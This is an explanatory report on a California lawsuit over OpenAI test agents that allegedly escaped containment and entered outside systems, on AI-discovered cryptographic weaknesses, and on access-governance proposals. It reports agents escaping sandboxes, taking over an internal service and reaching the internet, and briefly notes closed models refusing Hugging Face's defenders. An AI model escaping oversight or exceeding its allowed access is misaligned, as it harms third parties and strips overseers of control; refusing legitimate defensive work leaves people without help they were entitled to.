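California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, subpoenaed the company around the end of September and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its experiments.

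According to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told Bonta's office of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not all attacks on outsiders, although Bonta's own statements blur the difference. The complaint lists other outside systems that agents allegedly entered or misused, including Australian government websites and RubyGems, a code repository. It also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

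The state relies on two general laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled user as a violation. The orders on testing probably matter more than the penalties. The state is not seeking damages for Hugging Face.

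OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the outside inquiry and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers did have similar incidents, but that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

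The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering the subpoenas with public material and heavily redacted messages. The state still obtained a figure three times as high as the one OpenAI had made public, which suggests that legal powers can uncover facts that voluntary disclosure leaves out. Other states are also pressing OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that the office had joined a group of 15.

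### Do developers profit from a danger they create?

According to the complaint, the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. An opinion article in Mint suggests that developers may be following a "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model, in which they release models that can find and exploit flaws, then offer the organisations they have exposed subsidised access to tools that repair them. For example, OpenAI pledged $1 billion of defensive access about six weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

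Developers stand to benefit from the danger, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products and demand for them rises when AI attacks become more common. But the break-ins provide very little evidence that the companies want the danger. OpenAI started its trusted-access programme in February and Anthropic started Glasswing in April, months before either company announced a break-in. The Hugging Face attack also forced OpenAI to shut down a research model and led to a lawsuit against the company. It was poor advertising as well, because closed models refused to help Hugging Face's defenders, who had to use an open model instead.

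Developers can answer the general charge by saying that someone else would have built the same capability. This is a good answer because Kimi K3 can already occasionally attack a weakly defended network, so hospitals and water companies would need better defences even if OpenAI and Anthropic closed. But it does not excuse the break-ins, which happened because particular organisations failed to contain their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore object to describing models as "going rogue", which shifts attention from the people who switched off the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly.

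The developers also disclosed these incidents themselves. Anthropic deserves more credit for this than OpenAI, because two of its victims had noticed nothing and might never have found out. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI's technical report describes the missed warnings in detail, which a company that only wanted to advertise its models' power would have had good reason to leave out.

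A third defence is that testing reveals dangers before release. Testers do have to switch off a model's filters to learn what it can do, but the test doesn't require a route to other people's computers. The defence also doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed its security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

The incidents are strong evidence of poor competence. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and did not understand them, Anthropic overlooked intrusions for months, and AISI misjudged what a model would do with an open connection. AISI's case also weakens the inference that the companies had a commercial motive, because a government institute with no security product to sell made a comparable mistake.

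Haste is a more plausible motive than a wish to create demand. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The quick return to testing in July fits that allegation, but it also fits an honest belief that the repairs had worked. The messages OpenAI's staff exchanged between 5 and 7 July might show which explanation is right. METR's inquiry did not cover them, but California can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

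## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

The summer's break-ins happened while developers and a government institute were testing how well models could attack computers. Tests of models' mathematical skill created a problem that no developer can fix alone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

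### What public-key cryptography protects

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server must agree on a secret key over a connection that strangers may be reading. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. It uses pairs of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. The two are mathematically linked, so the system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

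In RSA, one of the two main families in use, the owner multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Gongora explains in *Digital security* that multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them would take even the most powerful conventional computers an impractical amount of time. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the owner takes a publicly known point G on a curve, adds it to itself k times under a special rule for addition, and publishes the result, Q = kG. The number k is the private key. Computing Q from k is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to recover k from Q.

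Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use signed certificates to confirm that a site belongs to a bank, and phones check a signature before installing an update. Someone who could compute private keys could therefore read private messages, impersonate the bank or pass off malicious software as an official update.

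Attackers can't forge signatures until an attack on the algorithm works, so replacing the algorithm before then prevents forgery. Secrets are harder to protect because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

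### What a weakness in the mathematics means

A mathematical weakness is a faster way to solve the problem an algorithm relies on. Unlike a software flaw, which is a mistake in a particular program, it affects every program that uses the algorithm, however carefully written.

The importance of a cryptographic weakness depends on how much faster it makes an attack. For P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, the best general methods for finding a private key needed about 2¹²⁸ operations, which would take a computer performing a billion billion operations per second roughly 11 trillion years. A method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ operations would be 268 million times faster but would still take 40,000 years. One that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Cryptographers would consider either improvement important, but only the second would make an attack practical. Outsiders don't know where on this scale the companies'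 findings fall.

Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a paper that researchers in Bochum, Germany, released in late October. The paper gives a method for attacking elliptic curves. The number of operations required grows roughly as 2 to the power of c × b / (log b)^¼, where b is the key size in bits and c is an unspecified constant. For large enough keys, the method needs fewer operations than older ones, but without a value for c it is unclear whether this holds for P-256, where b is 256. With logarithms to base 2, the attack would take about 2⁷⁶ operations if c were one half, but about 2¹⁵² if c were one, which is more than the old method needs. The researchers gave no figure for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

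The replacements are called post-quantum standards because their designers wanted them to withstand quantum computers. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, and his method also works on elliptic curves. The US standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

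In simplified form, the owner publishes a large table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where s is the private key and e is a list of small random errors. Ordinary algebra would reveal s if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they are included. A shortcut for factoring or elliptic curves doesn't help with this problem, so the companies could say that their findings leave the new standards intact.

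### Two discoveries that the public confused

Lattices may have their own weaknesses, and Anthropic had been studying them too. In November it showed cryptographers some results at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Rumours soon spread that an AI company had broken RSA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and Elon Musk said he had heard the RSA rumour from several people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

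Anthropic published four lattice papers on 30 November. The main result was a new attack on lattices with a repeating structure, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. It needs a quantum computer and improves on older attacks only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who reviewed the work, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the lowest security levels of the two standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Many people concluded that the scare was over.

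Two days later, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting algorithms in current use. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA published a joint statement the same day, and that evening eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the agencies' call.

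On 3 December, the Financial Times identified Anthropic and OpenAI as the source of the discoveries, and the companies confirmed it two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). News reports on 6 December added no technical details.

### Who knew what, and when

| | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings in full | "Recent months"; exact dates withheld |
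| NSA | What the companies reported | Before the rumours of late November |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Details from a private briefing | By 2 December |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Enough to call the discovery valid | By 3 December |
| Other governments | The public notices; early reports mention no briefings | 2 December |
| Most operators and the public | That some algorithms in use were weaker than expected | 2 December |

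The NSA's row is based on HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which dates the agency's first request to the companies to before the rumours began. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The companies also have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find it too.

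British officials knew more than most because the NSA had briefed them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics. His statement is independent evidence that the companies had not invented or exaggerated the result to impress investors. The NSA briefing shows how much a country's knowledge of the discovery depended on its ties to Washington, as did access to Mythos.

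American operators of power grids and banks may learn more before foreign ones do. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the three agencies promised in a joint statement to get critical infrastructure providers the information they need to secure their systems. The agencies made no comparable promise to foreign operators.

### How serious officials said the threat was

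The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the joint statement issued the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true, because an attack might be too expensive for criminals but worth the cost to a foreign intelligence service, or it might not work yet but be likely to improve. The NSA was also addressing people who keep military secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades.

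Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, sounded more worried, writing "This is no longer a drill". When someone asked which systems were affected, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version common in online finance. Prince's answer doesn't necessarily contradict that report, because he may have been giving cautious advice on what to replace rather than describing the discovery.

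The companies and the British government differ more in their timetables than in their language. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, rather than several years from now. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority services to move by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse called this sufficient but urged organisations that could go faster to do so, and said post-quantum methods already protected 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, said 2031 was "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

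The two companies that know most about the weaknesses have set themselves a much earlier deadline than the British government has set for hospitals and banks. They may think the danger is closer. But they are also rich and run mostly modern software, so they can move faster than a hospital, and they would look bad if they ignored their own warning. Without details of the weaknesses, a hospital director can't tell which explanation matters more.

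Investors also had to guess, because nobody has said whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Owners authorise payments with these signatures, so a practical attack on the curve would let thieves spend other people's coins. Bitcoin fell sharply, Bloomingbit reported in December. Anthropic's shares rose 15.5 per cent on 30 November, when it published the lattice papers. Amodei announced the training delay the same day, so it is hard to say how much the papers contributed to the rise.

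### The NSA's reported request to stop

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics, drawing on the Financial Times, gives a milder account in which the NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with the agency. The NSA did not immediately comment.

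The companies did not mention the request in their joint statement, but they defended the research. They argued that testing shows what a model can do before its release and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to keep models from helping develop new attacks. These measures are compatible with the milder version of the request, so the companies may have accepted part of it.

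The NSA has asked researchers for restraint before. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that academics voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The academics could still publish if the NSA objected, and other mathematicians could develop most of the same ideas with a pencil and a modest computer. A frontier developer has much rarer equipment, so persuading two companies to stop could make a real difference for a while.

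The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it could gain from keeping the weakness to itself. In December it told the world to abandon the affected family of algorithms, which counts somewhat against this suspicion because the change would make any such attack less useful. But old recorded messages would remain readable, and many foreign systems will take years to change.

### Whether secrecy was justified

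Coordinated disclosure gives maintainers time to write a patch, but a mathematical weakness in an algorithm can be fixed only by replacing the algorithm. Both ends of every connection then have to support the new one.

Upgrading a web server to the newest version of the standard for secure connections may take only a change of settings. But organisations also have to find every place where they use old cryptography, issue new certificates and sign their software again, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The hardest cases are devices with built-in security checks that cannot be updated after purchase. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that these may need new hardware. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according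 to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

This is a strong reason to withhold the method. If the companies published a working attack, defenders couldn't respond in time, and even perfect migration wouldn't protect messages somebody had already recorded. Even a method that is not yet practical could give a skilled reader most of the idea for a practical one.

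Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, but cryptographers worked out a likely candidate within days. Several pointed to P-256, which the NSA had dropped from its recommendations in 2015. By 4 December Google and Mozilla had announced that they were moving away from it, as *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports. After 15 March, Google's Chrome browser will show a full-page warning on sites with P-256 certificates. A little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 public key.

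Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries, so the expensive change it began rests on an inference, which may be correct. Foreign intelligence services can read the same clues and have more mathematical expertise than most hospitals, so not naming the affected algorithm probably hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers. The companies' best answer is that everyone should replace both RSA and elliptic curves anyway, but organisations without the staff or budget to replace both at once need to know which to replace first.

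Because of the silence, other countries also have to take the American assessment on trust. A central bank in Jakarta or Nairobi can't question the researchers or test whether "no immediate threat" is true of its own payment system, which may use older equipment than an American bank's. The joint statement tells it to follow the NSA's steps, so it has to take security advice from an agency that may be spying on it.

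The exact dates have much less to do with security. Publishing them might help rivals guess which model made the discovery, but it would also show how long the companies waited before telling the government and how long the government waited before warning everyone else. Anyone trading Bitcoin or shares could profit from early knowledge of such a weakness, which is another reason to keep a record that outsiders can inspect.

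Cryptographers normally trust an algorithm because many people have publicly tried to break it and failed. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers, urged frontier laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Publishing failed attacks is safer than publishing successful ones, and it would help everyone choose a replacement. Anthropic shared some of this information on 30 November, when it reported finding no better attack for conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system.

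The laboratories' silence also had drawbacks. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, called the episode "a clown show" because they said nothing while rumours spread. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy over the harmless lattice result for "unnecessary panic". *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the papers. The public could read an outside review of the lattice work, but for the more serious findings it has only the word of the companies and two governments.

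Secrecy will also protect the method only for a limited time. The companies warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and the Bochum paper shows that academics are working on related problems in the open. If Chinese models follow American ones in mathematics about as quickly as they do on cyber tasks, withholding the method will delay its rediscovery by months. Anthropic and OpenAI can protect themselves in that time, but most of the organisations on Britain's 2035 timetable will not have completed it by then.

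### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that discovers or acquires a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then say whether they have an interest, or "equity", in the decision. If the agencies disagree, a board decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Treasury.

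The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether a fix is possible. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

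The process has serious gaps. The NSA runs the secretariat although it has a strong interest in many of the decisions. A confidentiality agreement with a company can limit what officials may disclose. Outsiders learn very little about the results. In its report for 2023, the intelligence director's office said the government had disclosed 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept secret.

No agency has said whether the December findings went through this process. The process suits them poorly because its rules were written for flaws that a vendor can patch after receiving a private report. Nobody owns elliptic-curve mathematics, so warning everyone who relies on it would mean telling the public.

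The process is a presidential policy for federal agencies and doesn't bind companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable duty to consult people with opposing interests, write down their reasons or review the decision after a year. Their published disclosure policies for software assume that there is a maintainer and a deadline. For the cryptographic findings, the companies described "close consultation" with the US government on what to disclose and when, and they announced no date for releasing more. A foreign bank has no representative in these talks or on the American board, although on the board the State Department is supposed to raise the effect on other countries.

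### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had been more open about a less dangerous discovery. Its AI agents, working with human experts, found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys within weeks. One lets attackers get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys together, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

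DeepMind could name the algorithm and the key size at little risk. US standards have not allowed new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys since the end of 2013, and most software that supports them also accepts longer ones. Anyone responsible for an old system could check its key length to see whether the announcement affected them. P-256 is a much harder case because it is still in everyday use and its post-quantum replacements are not yet available everywhere.

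But DeepMind's announcement shows that a company can identify the affected systems without publishing a complete attack. Anthropic and OpenAI could say whether P-256 is affected while keeping the method secret. Attackers would learn little if the companies confirmed what cryptographers have already guessed. If the guess is wrong, browser makers and website owners are hurrying to replace P-256 while the algorithm that most needs replacing stays in use.

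## Proposals to make access decisions accountable

Foreign banks had no say in what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about the cryptographic weaknesses. An organisation refused access to a developer's strongest security model has similarly little say in that decision. Proposals for changing this range from an industry board to a public regulator, but in December 2026 a refused applicant still had nowhere outside the company to appeal.

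### What the law already requires

The largest frontier developers are subject to one European law and several American state laws. The American entries in the table draw on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
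| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect certain whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws governs who receives access to a model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out the same gap in the capability thresholds that regulators and developers use. The thresholds set out what a developer must do as its models improve, but include "little about who downstream may obtain that capability."

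The EU AI Act comes closest to making access decisions accountable. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. However, a hospital in Lisbon cannot use these powers to obtain a model. The powers also apply to models on the European market, so they may not help if a developer has kept a model out of Europe.

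California's law could indirectly make access decisions more accountable. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and justify any important change to it. Anthropic is not obliged to put its access criteria in that framework, but if it did, the state could hold the company to them.

Congress may override the state laws before anyone tries this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the proposed Frontier AI Act would displace state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called that "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states.

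On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws". Even then, the auditors would check whether a company's safeguards work, which would not help a bank that the company had refused access.

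### Six ways to review an access decision

The table compares six proposals. Their supporters leave many details open, so some entries show how a proposal would most naturally work.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could object | What the public would see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry board | Experts with separate funding | Refused applicants, if the rules allowed appeals | Rules and outcomes | Members could keep rivals out |
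| Public access process | Developers, through a neutral coordinator | Anyone, but only by public pressure | Criteria, deadlines, numbers refused | No power to overrule a developer |
| Statutory regulator | A public agency | Applicants, first to the agency and then in court | Criteria, and reasons without sensitive details | Months to write the rules |
| Tiers based on need | An independent certifying body | Applicants who dispute a tier | Requirements for each tier | A central record of who uses which model |
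| Liability | Courts | People who have suffered harm | Court records | Years, and only after the harm |
| Competition law | Competition authorities and courts | Customers and rival suppliers | Published decisions | Years |

### An industry board or a public process

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes turning Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board and funding. It argues that self-regulation is more credible when independent experts do the assessing, when staying out puts a company at a serious disadvantage, when most of the industry takes part, and when a regulator, insurer or court takes the body's decisions into account. American nuclear utilities set up such a body after the accident at Three Mile Island, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar interest in each other's conduct. If the three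 biggest cloud companies refused to carry models from developers that stayed out, few developers would stay out.

The proposed board would mainly judge whether a model was safe to launch. To review access as well, it would have to hear from the people a developer had refused. American finance offers a precedent. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, decides which firms may join, and a firm it rejects can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. A software supplier could have the same right to appeal an AI board's decision, but Congress would first have to assign a public agency to hear the appeal.

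One proposal is to use existing law rather than wait for Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already pursue a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then doesn't. An advertising body that relies on the threat of FTC action has taken more than 120 compliance actions. The approach works only if the promise is specific, because a developer that has promised only to consider every application can reject them all without breaking that promise.

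Having competitors on the board would also create a legal risk. In 1945 the US Supreme Court struck down rules that let members of the Associated Press, a news cooperative, keep their local rivals from joining. If CrowdStrike could vote on another security vendor's application for access to Mythos, that vendor could make a similar complaint.

A public process of the kind that Garg, the Comcast researcher, called for in June would be simpler. Researchers and vendors developed the customs of vulnerability disclosure over many years, often through neutral organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to vendors and normally publishes them after 45 days. A similar coordinator could check an applicant's identity once and send a single application to several developers. The developers would still decide, but they would do so by a published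 deadline and give reasons. The coordinator could also publish how many applicants each developer had refused, by country and industry. This would require no new law and would probably add days rather than months to a decision.

But vendors respect disclosure deadlines largely because a researcher they ignore can publish the flaw, and a water company that a developer ignores has no similar leverage. A coordinator would therefore help most when nobody had considered an applicant, which may have been Congo's problem, and least when a developer had deliberately refused one.

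The process would also have to be quick. Broadband Breakfast reported that Daniel Castro, who spoke on the same panel as Garg, estimated that China was three to six months behind. Amy Robertson of MITRE wanted early access to go to organisations that can act on what they find and share it. That makes sense during a short head start, but it favours organisations with large security teams. Garg warned that many others cannot validate findings, choose which to fix first and install patches at scale. A coordinator could find these applicants an engineer as well as access to a model.

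### A regulator or tiers based on need

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments of countries with frontier developers to publish their criteria and procedures for restricting models. They also want developers to prepare schemes that keep models available to allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when other users lose access. If such a scheme had existed in June, a German grid operator might have kept access to Mythos 5 while the Commerce Department and Anthropic argued about a jailbreak.

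A regulator could publish its criteria and its yearly number of refusals without naming anyone. It would have to give each refused applicant written reasons, which the applicant could challenge in court. This proposal comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the regulator would have to answer to judges and legislators.

The main objection is that a new model can arrive before officials have finished writing rules for the last one. A law could let the agency impose a restriction immediately in an emergency, which would lapse unless the agency gave reasons within a month. Industry resistance is another obstacle. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version of Trump's June order that would have allowed more time for testing before release.

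Access decisions would remain political even with published criteria. If rival authorities claim to run a country's power grid, somebody has to decide which one gets the model. That decision belongs with a government more than with a company. But an American regulator would make it with American interests in mind, and American courts would probably be reluctant to interfere.

Toh and Jain propose sorting models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter checks on users at each successive tier. A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it can act, how much damage a mistake would do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the model would go in the highest. A moderately skilled model that can work unsupervised for long periods and start other agents could therefore end up in the top tier.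 Only organisations with a legitimate need and adequate safeguards would get access to that tier, and every use would be recorded.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have access tiers, so Toh and Jain's proposal differs mainly in who would set them. They consider developers, legislators and an independent body. Developers can act quickly, but nobody verifies their judgement. Legislators have authority, but they work slowly and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify each tier using published tests.

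Judging applicants by need would be fairer to small countries than counting how many people an attack could affect. But the organisations with the greatest need often have the weakest security, so a scanning service like Anthropic's would be safer for them than direct access. A central register showing which utilities use which tools would also be a risk, because it would be valuable to an attacker.

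### Liability and competition law

Lawsuits let people outside the industry make a developer answer questions under oath. They can also bring out internal documents, and California hopes to obtain OpenAI's this way. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants developers to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed every safety rule.

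Liability would do little for refused applicants and could make their position worse. If Anthropic supplies Mythos to a careless power company and a thief misuses the company's account, the victims may sue Anthropic. If Anthropic refuses a hospital and criminals then break into its systems, the hospital will probably have no claim, because a business generally has no duty to supply a stranger. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Anthropic to refuse any applicant it had doubts about. A legislature could correct this by limiting liability for developers that admit applicants under published criteria and take reasonable precautions. It could also require developers to serve qualified applicants on fair terms, as legislatures have long required of railways and telephone companies.

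Competition law is better suited to helping customers that get access and then can't leave. Tying means selling one product on condition that the buyer also takes another. OpenAI's free credits for water utilities aren't tying as long as the utilities can also use Claude. A competition authority would have a stronger case if a developer offered its best defensive model only to customers that also moved their office software to its products or stopped using a rival's scanner. The authority could require the developer to let departing customers take their findings and settings with them.

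Competition authorities would find it much harder to make a developer supply someone it had refused. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no duty to assist its rivals. In *Bronner* (1998), where an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, the European Court of Justice set a strict test that required access to be indispensable, not just convenient. A refused bank's case would be different because the bank is a customer, not a rival, but Anthropic could still point to OpenAI as an alternative and to security as a reason for refusing. Such cases are also slow, while a head start in cyber defence lasts months. The European Commission took more than five years to decide a competitor's 1998 complaint against Microsoft.

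### Amodei's proposals and who would gain from them

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Mathur details them in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
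3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, and Anthropic did not get such a process in June. But his five principles, like his earlier statements, all concern whether a model is safe to build or release, not who receives it.

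Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that the plan's rules would favour Anthropic and give oversight to people close to the company. On the left, Representative Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough and promoted a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

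It is reasonable to suspect that incumbents would benefit. Testing and auditing cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, which already works with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants to stop chip shipments to China, end remote access from China to data centres and act against distillation, all of which would hold back competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open-weight models, arguing that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. If Congress restricted open-weight models, it would remove the only kind of competitor that can reach users without a gatekeeper's permission.

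Some details of Amodei's proposal count against the suspicion that it is self-serving. Companies that write rules for their own benefit tend to ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei proposed the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also do the most harm to the company whose newest models are best at AI research, which could well be Anthropic.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. It argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The November plan would partly meet this objection by letting regulators block models, provided that Congress grants them that power and the evaluators' findings can trigger it. A public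 agency could also assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers, which would largely answer the complaint that they are too close to Anthropic.

Congress has a new opportunity to act. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump can still veto a bill, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly.

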